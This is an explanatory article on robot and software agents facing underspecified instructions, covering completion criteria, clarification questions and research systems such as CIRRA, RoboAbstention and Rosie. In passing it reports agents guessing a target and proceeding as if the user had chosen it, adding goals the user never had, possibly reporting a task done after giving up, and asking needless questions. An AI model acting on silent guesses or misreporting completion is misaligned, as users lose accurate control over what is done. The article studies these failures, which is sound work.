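# When a task does not say what "enough" means: robots and software agents that ask instead of guessing

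## What an instruction leaves out

A task is underspecified when its instruction leaves out, or leaves unclear, something needed to do it as the user intends. Everyday requests are often underspecified, but this seldom matters between people because the listener has done the chore before and has roughly the same standards. The problem has existed for decades in machines that take orders in ordinary language. Language models have made it more pressing because a home robot or software agent built on one will accept almost any sentence as an order and start work on it.

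Suppose someone tells a home robot to wipe down the kitchen counters and then goes upstairs. The instruction specifies an action and a place, but not how clean the counters must be, whether to begin now or after lunch, what counts as finished, or how long to scrub at a burnt ring before giving up. It also leaves out whether the robot may move the toaster and the pile of post, and which of the bottles under the sink it may use on marble.

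A condition that settles any of these points is a *goal criterion*. The *completion criterion* is the condition that must hold for the task to count as done: no crumbs, say, or no visible stains. Where it depends on a measured quantity, the value that counts as "enough" is the *threshold*, such as two specks per tile. The *start condition* is the event or state that allows the robot to begin, perhaps the end of breakfast. A *stop condition* is anything that ends the task, whether success, a time limit, giving up or an order from the user. The *permitted context* is the set of places, times, objects and actions the user allows, so the toaster, the post and the bleach all fall under it. Written out as a task record, the order looks like this:

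| Field | What the user has said |
|---|---|
| Action | wipe down |
| Permitted context: place | the kitchen counters |
| Completion criterion and threshold | (empty) |
| Start condition | (empty) |
| Stop conditions other than success | (empty) |
| Permitted context: objects the robot may move | (empty) |
| Permitted context: cleaners the robot may use | (empty) |

A robot's record needs separate fields for whether it finished the task and whether it stopped working. If a robot cleaning a counter gives up on a burnt ring after ten minutes and its record has one field for both, it may well report that the counter is clean.

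*A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) describes a goal specification as the part of a task that conveys when the task counts as complete. If $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, a goal picks out a subset $S_G$, and the agent has succeeded once the current state is in $S_G$. Several subsets fit the instruction about the counters equally well. One contains every state without crumbs, a smaller one contains every state without crumbs or stains, and the smallest contains only those states in which the surface is also disinfected. A robot could always aim for the smallest, which would satisfy all three readings, but it would take far longer and might use bleach where the user would never have allowed it.

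Some instructions only look incomplete. One of Hartmann and Koller's examples is a request to play a playlist with enough songs for today's entire workout. "Enough" has a definite value here, which the agent can get by finding out how long the workout lasts. It can't look up what counts as enough for the counters. Hartmann and Koller also point out that most test environments require the agent to declare that it has finished, while some detect the goal state automatically. In a kitchen, the agent has to judge for itself when it has finished.

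Someone eventually has to write down what counts as enough, if only to score the result. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a benchmark that has language models control a simulated humanoid, lists a plain goal and a separate success test for each of its ten tasks. Watering every potted plant with the kettle requires at least 60 ml in each pot and at most 20% spilled. Pouring the kettle's water through a coffee dripper requires at least 150 ml through the dripper and at most 5% spilled. Nobody could infer from the goals alone that the robot may spill four times as large a share when watering the plants as when making the coffee.

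### Missing, vague and ambiguous

A criterion is *missing* if the user has said nothing about it, such as when to start on the counters. It is *vague* if it has no sharp boundary. Adding "until they're clean" to the order would fill the completion field but leave the boundary between clean and nearly clean undefined. A criterion is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct readings. "Wipe down," for example, can mean passing a cloth over every surface once or wiping until the dirt is gone.

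In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue that robotics researchers have used these terms in contradictory ways and have neglected vagueness most, because they tend to overlook it or treat it as part of something else. An order to clean a table thoroughly is their example of vagueness, and an order to pick up the apple when several apples are on the table is their example of ambiguity. Both problems can occur in the same order. Telling a robot to move closer to the table, in a room with several tables, doesn't specify which table or how close, and clarifying one does not clarify the other.

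They distinguish both from uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge. A robot that cannot see whether a toy car is under the table can move and look, but it cannot learn from looking at a kitchen counter that the user wanted the job done after lunch.

The right reply also depends on whether a criterion is ambiguous, missing or vague. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) presents a benchmark for robots that ought to query or decline an order. In one scene, the robot is told to move "the bottle" when there are two similar bottles, so it should ask which one. Another instruction is to put "it" where it belongs, with several objects in view, so the robot has to find out both what to move and where it should go. When a criterion is ambiguous, the robot can offer a short list of options. When the criterion is missing, the robot may have nothing to list, and when it is vague, someone has to set the cutoff.

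Other researchers define the terms differently. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls an instruction ambiguous when too little information or vague wording forces the agent to either guess dangerously or ask for clarification. This definition groups all three cases together, but it usefully excludes vagueness that does no harm. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents, separates missing information from ambiguous information and tests each for the goal, the context and the constraints, because an agent that isn't told the goal tends not to finish the task, while one that isn't told a constraint finishes but violates it.

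### From a sentence to a motion

The *planner*, the part of the system that turns an instruction into a sequence of actions, has to handle all this. Today it is often a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in camera images. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces the idea to SayCan, a 2022 Google system. Given a spill to clean, SayCan's language model broke the job into steps such as getting a rag and driving to the spill. It could use general knowledge, such as the fact that a placemat makes a poor rag, but it could not move the arm, so separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movement.

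A year later Google researchers trained a vision-capable language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to produce the movements themselves. The resulting *vision-language-action model* takes text and a camera image and outputs numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. The largest version produced one to three commands a second. π0, a later and much smaller model from Physical Intelligence, needs 73 milliseconds to produce a full second of motion. Many robots now combine the two kinds of model. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, one model uses the instruction and the camera video to plan, and another generates the movement commands.

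For the counters, the planner might list five steps: fetch a cloth, wet it, clear a stretch of counter, wipe, and check. The motion model carries out each step, the camera sends back a new picture, and the planner decides whether to go on. Most of the empty fields in the record must be filled at the "clear" and "check" steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes much the same role for language and vision models in robots: understanding what needs doing, deciding where objects belong, and tracking progress through a plan.

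Recognising progress is itself hard. Infobae's *Google crea un cerebro para que robots entiendan el mundo* (2026) reports that Google's planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 sorts progress on a task into five levels and picks the right one 57% of the time. It is 91% accurate at spotting a single decisive moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. But that accuracy can only be measured against an agreed right moment, and better vision won't tell a robot whether the user likes the cup full to the brim or with room for milk.

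Language models can now also drive robots without a specialised motion model, though with limited success. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the models Artificial Analysis tested, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes with the simulated humanoid, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The earlier GPT-6 Astra can directly set the gripper's positions on physical arms, but Understanding Robots notes that it pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next movement.

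### Default, inference or question

When an instruction leaves a field empty, the robot has to get the value another way. It can use a *default*, which is a value the designer fixed in advance. It can use *inference*, working out the value from context, past behaviour, demonstrations or general knowledge. Or it can ask the user a *clarification question*.

With a default, the user does not have to specify every detail when giving an order. Infobae describes robots running Gemini Robotics ER 2 that, by default, halt when a person comes near and resume only once the area is clear. Few people would want to set that rule again for every chore. A default of fifteen minutes for wiping counters works less well, because it is too long for a tiny kitchen and too short after a dinner party, and a user who does not know about it cannot change it.

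When a robot infers what an instruction leaves out, the user's work comes at the end, when they must check the result. The robot might see a spray bottle beside the sink and assume it is the usual cleaner, or follow the pattern of the last few Saturdays. It can do this only if the user has already left some evidence to infer from. If the robot guessed wrong, it will already have sprayed the marble by the time the user checks.

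A question needs the user's immediate attention. The user has to be within reach, understand the question, and have an answer. *CIRRA* (2026), a household-robot system that accepts new instructions while still carrying out old ones, keeps this burden fairly small. It checks whether each action in an instruction matches exactly one of the robot's skills, and whether the location is stated or the surroundings leave only one possibility. If a check fails, the system asks instead of guessing. It offers candidate answers that fit the robot's skills and known locations, then passes the completed instruction on for planning. These checks cover only what to do and where. An order to wipe down the kitchen counters would probably pass both, and the robot would start with every other field still empty.

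One job can call for more than one way of filling in what the instruction leaves out. In an example from Sun and colleagues, OSSA, a planning system for household robots, is told to clear a table with a whole apple and a cut apple on it. It puts the whole apple in the cabinet and asks for more information about the cut one. A sensible robot cleaning the counters might take its time limit from a default, infer which cleaner to use from the bottle by the sink, and use its one question to ask how clean the counters need to be.

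Some missing details, though, can come only from the user. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous orders for a kitchen robot, includes a class of orders that depend on the user's preferences, and pairs orders with a question and an answer that resolve the ambiguity. These orders came from a prompt to change as few words as possible in a clear task, so a complete order and an incomplete one can look nearly identical.

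### Why people leave criteria out

Often the criterion seems too obvious to mention. People don't tell a robot, for example, not to dry the counter with a clean shirt. Asking about such things only irritates them, and a default or a guess will usually be right.

Sometimes the speaker has not decided what counts as enough. A person may have no standard for the counters until they see the result, so the robot has nothing to infer, however much it has recorded about the household. Asking at least makes the person decide, though they may make up the answer on the spot. Sun and colleagues come close to this case when they write that blurred boundaries can come from the user's thinking as well as from the thing itself. But they argue from dictionary definitions and worked examples and did not observe people giving orders, so it remains unclear how often indecision is the cause.

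Or the speaker trusts the listener to use common sense and work out something reasonable that the speaker never thought through. Language models have a good deal of general common sense, as with the placemat and the rag, but they have no such access to the local kind, such as one family's rule that nobody touches the radio by the window.

People notice what an instruction leaves out when they watch a robot work. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing household tasks, and collected 1,893 questions those people would want to ask the robot. Thirty-five were about how the robot knows it has achieved a goal, such as how it can tell that food is ready to serve. Another 33 were about how it knows some other property of its goal, such as the right time to feed the cat. One participant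 wanted to know which tasks the robot thought were part of cleaning a room.

Thirty-five is under 2% of the total, and the participants were answering a survey about robots they had not instructed, so the count is a poor guide to how often owners would ask at home. The importance ratings are more informative. On a five-point scale, participants rated questions about how the robot knows things 0.37 points higher than questions about why it did something. The written reports also drew more questions about the details of the work than the videos did, 36% of all questions against 16%. A line such as "I cleaned the dishes" doesn't specify how clean they should be, and neither did the order. One participant directly questioned the robot's decision to guess rather than ask: "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?"

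## How a machine notices that a criterion is missing

A robot can only ask about a gap it has noticed, and designers have three main ways to help it notice one. They can list in advance what each skill needs and have the robot check the list, have a language model judge whether the instruction is complete, or look for signs in the user's own demonstrations of the task. Each works to some extent, but researchers have tested them mostly on which object the user means and where it should go, and hardly at all on how much is enough or when to stop.

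### Checking a list of required fields

The oldest approach treats an instruction as a form with blanks. Pramanick, Sarkar and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Your instruction may be crisp, but not clear to me!*, used this approach to build a dialogue engine called TCAR and tried it on a simulated telepresence robot, the kind that attends a meeting on someone's behalf. Each type of task has a template that describes the world before the robot starts (the preconditions) and after it finishes (the postconditions). In a bringing task, for instance, an object has to move from one place to another, so the template has blanks for the object and both places.

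When a user types "bring me the pen," TCAR classifies the sentence as an instruction rather than a greeting or a question, predicts the type of task, and picks out the words that fill the template's blanks. For any blank still empty, it consults a knowledge base of facts about the room and the robot. If the robot is already holding the pen, the pen's original location isn't needed. If the knowledge base has no answer, TCAR asks a question written for that blank, such as "From where do I bring it?" Once the blanks are filled, an ordinary planning program works out the movements.

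Pramanick and colleagues tested this on 431 tasks from robot competitions, with a simulated user who always gave the right answer. Without any questions, the system produced a valid plan for 42.5% of the tasks. Asking for whatever the instruction left out raised this to 77.5%, and TCAR reached 90.9%. TCAR gained the last 13 percentage points by working out what "it" referred to and carrying information over from one task to the next, rather than by asking more questions. When 12 people then typed in 113 tasks of their own, the robot carried out 85 of them in simulation, and 38 of those 85 needed at least one question.

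The questions Pramanick and colleagues list for missing information cover where to get an object, where to put it, which device to switch on or off, and where to search. None is about an amount or a stopping point. TCAR's templates do contain a completion criterion, the postcondition, but the designer wrote it and the robot never asks about it. A wiping template in this style would probably have the postcondition that the table is clean, which is either true or false, and the only blank would be for which table.

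*CIRRA*, from October 2026, still works from a list, though a language model now does the checking. It records five things about each step of a job: the skill, the object, the location, whether the step is done, and whether the robot may interrupt it. Only the skill and the location can prompt a question.

CHIRP, the text benchmark used to test CIRRA, has 120 episodes. Each one stops partway through a household chore, at the moment the user asks for something else. The robot has to merge the new request into its current work, queue it for later, stop its work to handle an emergency, or ask a question. CIRRA made the right choice in 74.2% of episodes, compared with 59.2% for a language model that simply picked one of the four reactions and 44.2% for the best of the rival methods that rewrite the whole plan.

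Nearly all of CIRRA's errors began when a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, translated the request into structured steps. It got the translation exactly right only 35.8% of the time, and in those episodes CIRRA chose correctly 93.0% of the time. Most of the errors ended in the robot asking for clarification of a request that was already clear, which is safer than taking a wrong action. With a 32-billion-parameter model, CIRRA's score rose to 91.6%, and the score of the language model choosing on its own rose to 87.5%. CIRRA's lead shrank from 15 points to about 4, so a strict checklist seems to help a weak model much more than a strong one.

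Only 21 of the 120 episodes require a question, and the trials on a physical humanoid did not test ambiguity. Nine of the 21 exist because the benchmark's designers ruled that a vague destination never identifies a room. Under this rule, the robot must ask where to go when told "The kitchen recycling goes out too", although most households put their recycling in the same place every week. A required field can therefore make a machine ask needless questions as well as useful ones.

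A machine can also fail to ask the question that matters. In the CHIRP benchmark, a robot told "Wipe down the table too" should ask which table. If it is told "The living room table needs a wipe too", it should add the job to its queue without asking anything, so it never finds out how clean the table has to be. The benchmark's format doesn't allow a step to have a duration, so it could not represent an order to scrub for ten minutes and then give up.

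A robot can't notice that a field is empty if nobody listed that field. Designers could add fields for how clean, how long and when to begin, much as engineers' requirement templates have slots for timing. But different skills need different fields, and most of them don't matter on most days. The order to wipe down the kitchen counters left five fields empty, and few people would put up with five questions before the robot started.

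### Leaving it to the model's judgement

A language model could in principle detect a missing criterion that no designer had thought of, without being given a list. Its training text includes enough about kitchens to cover the fact that marble stains and that people disagree about what counts as clean. It may not detect such gaps in practice.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* tests this with RoboAbstention, a set of 1,250 images from robotics datasets and 6,069 instructions, none of which the robot should carry out as given. The robot abstains if it refuses, points out the problem or asks a question instead of acting. The researchers wrote the instructions by having a model list the objects in each image. They then used fixed rules to find problems in the list, such as two red bowls, and templates to turn each problem into an instruction, such as "pick up the red bowl." Another model classified each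 response as an action or an abstention, and agreed with human judges on 97.5% of a sample of 200.

The instructions fall into eight categories. For each category, the table gives the share of instructions on which the models abstained, as an average over the six main models tested and for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed as a planner for robots.

| Category | Example | Instructions | Six-model average | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
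|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | Hand over a rubber duck when there is none | 1,250 | 41.3% | 31.7% |
| Ambiguous referent | Move the wooden block when there are several | 420 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Subjective intent | Hand over the user's favourite drink | 242 | 25.0% | 60.3% |
| Underspecified intent | Move "that" over "there" | 1,246 | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Physical infeasibility | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 9.3% | 6.0% |
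| Missing capability | Say whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 17.9% | 19.6% |
| Contradictory instructions | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 23.7% | 16.6% |
| False premise | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| All | | 6,069 | 20.5% | 16.5% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, on 9.2%. The models were much better at noticing that an object was missing than that there were two matching objects. GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the 420 ambiguous instructions. Its most common failure, with 964 cases across the benchmark, was to pick one plausible target and carry on as if the user had named it. Extra reasoning made abstention less common. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate fell from 14.2% with reasoning switched off to 9.8% at the highest setting, perhaps because a model that reasons for longer finds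 more ways to make an instruction workable.

These low scores are partly due to the standard prompt, which told each model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task and never mentioned that it could ask or refuse. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, the researchers added a list of situations that call for abstaining, with an example of each. This raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6%, and GPT-5.4 Mini from 15.4% to 88.6%. The list without the examples raised the Gemini model to 90.8%, so most of the failure was not due to a lack of ability.

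The results don't show that a better prompt solves the problem, because the added list covers the same eight kinds of trouble that the benchmark tests. Every instruction in the benchmark also calls for abstention, so a robot that refused every order would score 100%. The scores can't show whether the prompt made the models abstain on clear orders too. The researchers included one clear order among their examples, a request to pick up the only blue sponge in sight, but did not measure how the models handled others like it. The scores date from May 2026, and the models tested do not include Gemini Robotics ER 2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

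RoboAbstention barely covers amounts. Its "underspecified intent" category covers instructions that leave out an object or place. "Subjective intent" could in principle cover what counts as clean enough, but the benchmark builds those instructions from groups of similar objects, so the robot has to choose a mug or a snack and never has to decide when to stop. The category closest to a completion criterion is the false premise, where the goal state already holds. On average, the models missed this 88% of the time.

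*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) came closer to testing for a missing completion criterion, because it removed parts of the goal. Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems of five standard types, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each problem was in a file that listed the objects, the starting facts and the goals. They then deleted between one and five goals from the robot's copy, and the language model had to name all the goals the person really had.

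The model was also given the plan that the person expected the robot to follow, which provided clues. If that plan has a rover calibrate its camera for a target that no listed goal mentions, the person probably wants a picture of that target. But some of the person's beliefs about the starting situation were false, so the model could not assume the plan was correct.

Qwen3.5-27B identified exactly the missing goals in 15% to 56% of problems, depending on the type, and Gemma-4-26B in 8% to 32%. None of the models asked a question unprompted, but the prompt asked for the goals outright, which gave them little reason to ask anything first.

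Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, with another language model playing the user. Gemma's success at block stacking rose from 18% to 55%. The other gains were smaller, and Qwen did slightly worse on two of the five types. The models also became more likely to add goals the user did not have. When the final request was worded the same way, the share of answers containing such goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

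The simulated user may partly explain these results. It sometimes listed all the goals, leaving the model nothing to work out, and at other times made false statements, such as that the robot's list was already complete. Real people would make different mistakes. The study also used only fairly small open models, so the best current systems might notice more.

Each goal in these problems, such as one block resting on another, is either true or false, so even here no threshold is missing. But one of the models' questions was whether the person wanted all the packages moved or only some of them. A cleaning robot needs to ask this kind of question about extent, and the answer determines when the job is finished.

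A model that relies on its own judgement can't ask about something it treats as settled. Statistical techniques such as conformal prediction can make its confidence a better guide to when it should ask, but they can't add an interpretation of the order that the model never considered.

### Reading signs in demonstrations

Some users teach a robot by showing it what to do, often by guiding its arm through the task. Their demonstrations can reveal missing criteria that they would never think to mention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, presented at a robotics conference in 2026) describes a method that looks for these criteria in how the demonstrations differ.

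Suppose someone guides a robot arm several times as it carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The cup stays upright every time, but it passes 10 cm from a laptop, then 40, then 25. The steady cup suggests the person was taking care to keep it level. The varying distance could mean that they don't mind how close the coffee gets to the laptop, or that they were too busy with the cup to control it.

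The method describes each motion $\xi$ by a set of *features*, such as the tilt of the cup and the distance to the laptop. It assumes that people tend to produce motions that score well on the features they care about:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the value of feature $i$ added up over the motion, $\theta_i$ is how much the feature matters to the person, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. $\theta_i$ and $\beta_i$ appear only as a product. If the product is close to zero, the person may be indifferent ($\theta_i \approx 0$) or may have been distracted ($\beta_i \approx 0$). The robot can't learn which from more demonstrations of the same kind, so it has to ask.

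To decide what to ask about, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. This figure is hard to interpret alone because some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulate many motions in advance, some that control the feature and some that ignore it, and the robot checks which group the person's demonstrations resemble. A language model removes features that people rarely care about, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot then names the remaining features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this into account.

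When the machine learns from the old and new demonstrations together, it relies on the new ones for the features it named and on the old ones for everything else. In simulation, this method usually needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the person's preferences than asking about features at random.

Merker and colleagues also tried it with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before collecting new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the motion it would currently choose, or named the neglected feature. The researchers then scored the motions the robot chose after learning, normalising the scores to the possible range. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its motion.

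The improvement is small, and much of it came from the way the robot combined the two sets of demonstrations. Without that weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. But when the robot named the feature, nearly everyone reported concentrating on it, while people who had only watched the robot's motion often misjudged what was wrong. The question did not make the work feel easier, and participants did not clearly prefer it. Five liked the named feature best, five liked seeing the motion, and two preferred no guidance.

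Asking for another demonstration also puts the burden back on someone who has just struggled to give a good one. Merker, Walker and Bobu's follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), instead has the robot show the user two motions and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter, and discards its beliefs about the neglected ones. It then picks the pair of motions it expects to learn the most from. Since nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the two motions tend to differ in those.

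In simulation, the new starting beliefs improved the score after five questions by an average of 13.0% over the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. In a study with another 12 people, better-aimed questions and naming the feature each improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. Again, participants showed no significant preference for it. One was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against everything else, and the simulations suggest this is a real difficulty. When only one feature was missing, answers that focused on it helped at first, but the robot's performance declined after more questions because it was learning nothing about how to balance that feature against the others.

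In both studies, the researchers gave the robot the correct feature to ask about. The studies therefore show that people can make use of a question about the right feature, but not that the robot can identify that feature from real people's demonstrations. Merker and colleagues point out that if the robot wrongly decides that the person neglected a feature, it discards something it had learned correctly and starts from a worse position than before.

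The first study also could not show how the method handles indifference, because the researchers had told participants that all the features mattered. A real user may not care how near the cup passes to the laptop, and asking that person to demonstrate the right distance makes no sense. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters at all. The opposite mistake seems just as likely. Someone may always wipe the counters after dinner only because that is when they have time, but a robot that assumes people care about whatever they do consistently would treat the hour as part of the task and never ask about it.

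Of the three approaches, this one comes closest to dealing with amounts, since distance is a quantity. But the robot learns how much weight to give closeness to the laptop relative to its other aims, not a minimum distance. The features also describe how to carry a cup, and none of them determines when the job is done. A feature that did might be the number of crumbs left each time the person stops wiping. If that number varied widely, the robot would have good reason to ask how clean the counter needs to be. Neither study tried this, and someone would still have to add the crumb count to the list of features first.

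## Asking what counts as finished

A planning program can treat closing a drawer as a single change from open to closed, so the action is finished as soon as the program applies that change. But wiping a counter takes many strokes, and how much each one cleans depends on what is on the counter. The robot may also have to wait for a cleaning product to work. The movement itself doesn't show when the counter is clean enough, so the robot needs separate knowledge of when to stop.

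Huffman and Laird, in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995), built this kind of knowledge into Instructo-Soar, a program that learned new tasks for a simulated robot from English instructions. Simpler planners described each action by one list of effects, so they never had to work out when it was over. Instructo-Soar's actions could have a series of effects over time, respond to outside events, or wait for them. Each action therefore had a completion criterion, called its *termination conditions*, which listed the facts that must hold for the action to count as complete. For picking up a block, these might be that the robot is holding the block and its arm is raised.

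A robot has two ways to learn from its user what counts as finished. It can do the task once under instruction, guess the criterion from the result, and have the user correct the guess. Or it can ask an open question about the goal before it starts.

### Proposing a list for the user to correct

Instructo-Soar starts with a few simple movements, such as going to a table, raising the arm and closing the hand. It has no idea how to pick anything up. When the instructor orders it to pick up the red block, it asks how, and the instructor gives the steps one at a time: go to the yellow table, move the arm above the block, lower it, close the hand, raise the arm. Then the instructor enters "The operator is finished." (An operator is the program's term for an action.)

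The program now knows that the task is complete, but not which facts about the scene make it complete. It assumes that everything that has changed since the order belongs to the criterion. If $F_0$ is the set of facts that held when the instructor gave the order, and $F_1$ the set that holds at the end, the guess is

$$\hat{G} = F_1 \setminus F_0,$$

which means every fact in $F_1$ that was not already in $F_0$. For the red block, it works out like this:

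| Fact | When the order came | At the end | In the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the yellow table | no | yes | yes |
| The robot is holding the block | no | yes | yes |
| The block and the gripper are in the air | no | yes | yes |
| The block is red | yes | yes | no |

The first fact is incidental, since the robot is at the yellow table only because the block was there. Instructo-Soar shows the instructor its list, and the instructor can remove the condition by replying that the robot doesn't have to be docked at the yellow table. If the instructor overlooked this condition, the robot would treat standing at a table as part of picking something up.

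The rule can also leave out something essential. If the robot is learning to build a toy stoplight from coloured blocks, the colours matter even though they never change. The instructor can therefore add conditions as well as remove them.

The same thing would happen in a kitchen. By the time a robot has wiped the counters, the crumbs are gone, the cloth is wet, the toaster has moved a few inches and the dishwasher has finished its cycle. The user would have to strike out all but the first of these changes, and might want to add that the pile of post should still be there.

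The criterion also helps the robot learn how to do the task. During the first attempt, Instructo-Soar can only memorise the steps, because it has no information about their purpose. Once it has the termination conditions, it simulates each step and identifies which features of the situation made the step lead to the goal. The instruction to go to the yellow table becomes a more general rule to go to whichever table the object is on, if the object is small enough to grip. The robot can then pick up a green block without further teaching, and can recover if another robot takes the block away. A wrong condition in the list would distort this learning too, because the program would search for steps that bring it about.

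### Asking for the goal outright

Rosie, a robot that Laird's group at the University of Michigan has developed since 2012, can ask for the goal before it starts work. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) explains that Rosie begins a task by building a description of the state it has to bring about. The first time someone orders it to store a blue cylinder, it can't build this description because it has no goal recorded for "store", so it asks what the goal is. The instructor replies that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry closed. Rosie gets this answer from the user, whereas the designers of the dialogue engine TCAR wrote the equivalent in advance.

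*Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks* (Mininger and Laird, 2018) follows a delivery task in a simulated office from the first order to later use. The instructor tells Rosie to deliver the package to David. Rosie has never been given a "deliver" task before, so it creates a record with slots for the object and the person. It then asks for the goal or the first action, and the instructor replies that the goal is that David is holding the package.

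Rosie turns this reply into a condition it can check, which we could write as holding(David, package). Since David and the package both appeared in the order, it assumes that they are only this delivery's details and links them to the two slots:

| | First delivery | Later delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Deliver the package to David | Deliver a soda to Bethany |
| Object slot | the package | a soda |
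| Person slot | David | Bethany |
| Completion criterion | David is holding the package | Bethany is holding the soda |

Rosie would normally plan the rest by itself. For this demonstration, Mininger and Laird had removed its knowledge of what picking something up achieves, so its search for a plan failed and it asked what to do next. The instructor told it to pick up the package. Rosie worked out that it had to find David and give him the package, and it recognised that the task was complete once he had it. When the order for Bethany's soda comes, Rosie fills in the slots and does not ask about the goal again. If there is no soda in the room, it can work out that it has to find one first.

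Rosie treats anything that appears in the answer but not in the order as fixed. When the instructor teaches it to discard a soda can by saying that the can should be in the garbage, only the can becomes a slot. If told to discard a newspaper, Rosie would therefore put it in the garbage too, even in a household that recycles. It also can't learn to store milk in the fridge and cereal in the pantry unless the instructor uses a different verb for each.

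The instructors in these examples know what kind of answer Rosie can use. Someone at home who is asked for the goal of wiping the counters might well say "that they're clean," which is too vague for Rosie to check.

Describing a goal can also take more effort than showing one. The target arrangement of the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, took 69 words to describe in Rosie's limited English. In *Learning task goals interactively with visual demonstrations*, Kirk, Mininger and Laird (2016) therefore gave Rosie a version of Instructo-Soar's method. For household tasks, the instructor gives only the steps and says when the task is finished. Rosie then works out the goal, describes it in simple English, and lets the instructor correct it.

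This version of Rosie tracks what each of its own actions should add or remove, then builds the goal from the additions that still hold when it finishes. Suppose it stores a red block by opening the pantry, picking up the block, putting it inside and closing the door. Rosie includes the closed door in the goal because closing it was one of its actions. A simple comparison of the start and the end would leave the door out, since it was closed both times.

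Rosie's proposed goal can still include accidental details of the example. If the instructor is teaching it to move a red block to the table and the block is in a closed pantry, Rosie has to open the pantry first. It then proposes that the goal is for the block to be on the table and the pantry to be open. The instructor can correct this just by saying "Ignore the pantry." Without that correction, Rosie would open the pantry every time it moved anything, wherever the object started.

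Tracking its own actions would keep Rosie from adding the dishwasher to its list, but it also makes Rosie miss changes that belong in the goal. When it learns to cook a steak, it puts the steak on the stove and turns the stove on, and five seconds later the simulated steak is cooked. None of Rosie's actions has "cooked" as a direct effect, so Rosie leaves it out of the goal. The instructor has to include a step telling Rosie to wait until the steak is cooked, or add the condition afterwards.

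Kirk and colleagues counted the words an instructor needed with each method. Stating the goal took fewer words for discarding or moving an object, but giving the steps and letting Rosie extract the goal took fewer for cooking a steak or setting a table, partly because Rosie searched only two moves ahead and so needed some of the steps even when told the goal. They assumed perfect instruction, so the counts don't measure how often an ordinary user would miss a mistake in Rosie's proposal.

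### Tasks defined by their steps

Some tasks leave nothing behind for a robot to check. When a guard finishes patrolling a building, the building looks much as it did before. In a smaller example from *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, the robot must pull a drawer out and then return it to its initial opening. If a robot learned this task by comparing the start with the end, its list of changes could be empty, and a robot that had done nothing would pass.

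For some tasks, the test for completion has to include what happened along the way. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark, checks whether a robot passed certain points on its route, entered from the right direction or crossed a forbidden boundary. When a task calls for the same piano note twice, the robot must release the key before the second press counts.

Meriçli, Klee and colleagues (2014), in *An Interactive Approach for Situated Task Specification through Verbal Instructions*, define tasks entirely by their steps. They taught CoBot, a wheeled office robot at Carnegie Mellon University, by building what they call an *instruction graph* from spoken or typed commands. Each node in the graph is one of four kinds:

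- A *Do* node carries out an action without checking the sensors, such as going forward 5 metres.
- A *DoUntil* node continues an action until the sensors detect some condition, such as being 0.1 metres from a printed marker.
- A *Conditional* node chooses between two branches.
- A *GoTo* node jumps to another node, which makes loops possible.

A DoUntil node has a small completion criterion, but the task as a whole has none and ends when the robot reaches the end of the graph. In one example, CoBot drives from the lab to a café, using markers to find its way. If it sees the marker that means the café is open, it says it would like to order a cup of coffee. Otherwise, it shuts down. The task ends in either case, even if CoBot hasn't received any coffee.

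In another example, the robot keeps turning towards a marker and approaching it for as long as the marker is visible. "Follow the sign" has no final state, but the loop defines when to stop. Step-based tasks are also easy to correct. CoBot can read out each step and ask whether to keep it, so a user who sees the robot stop short of the counter can change 5 metres to 6 without teaching the whole task again.

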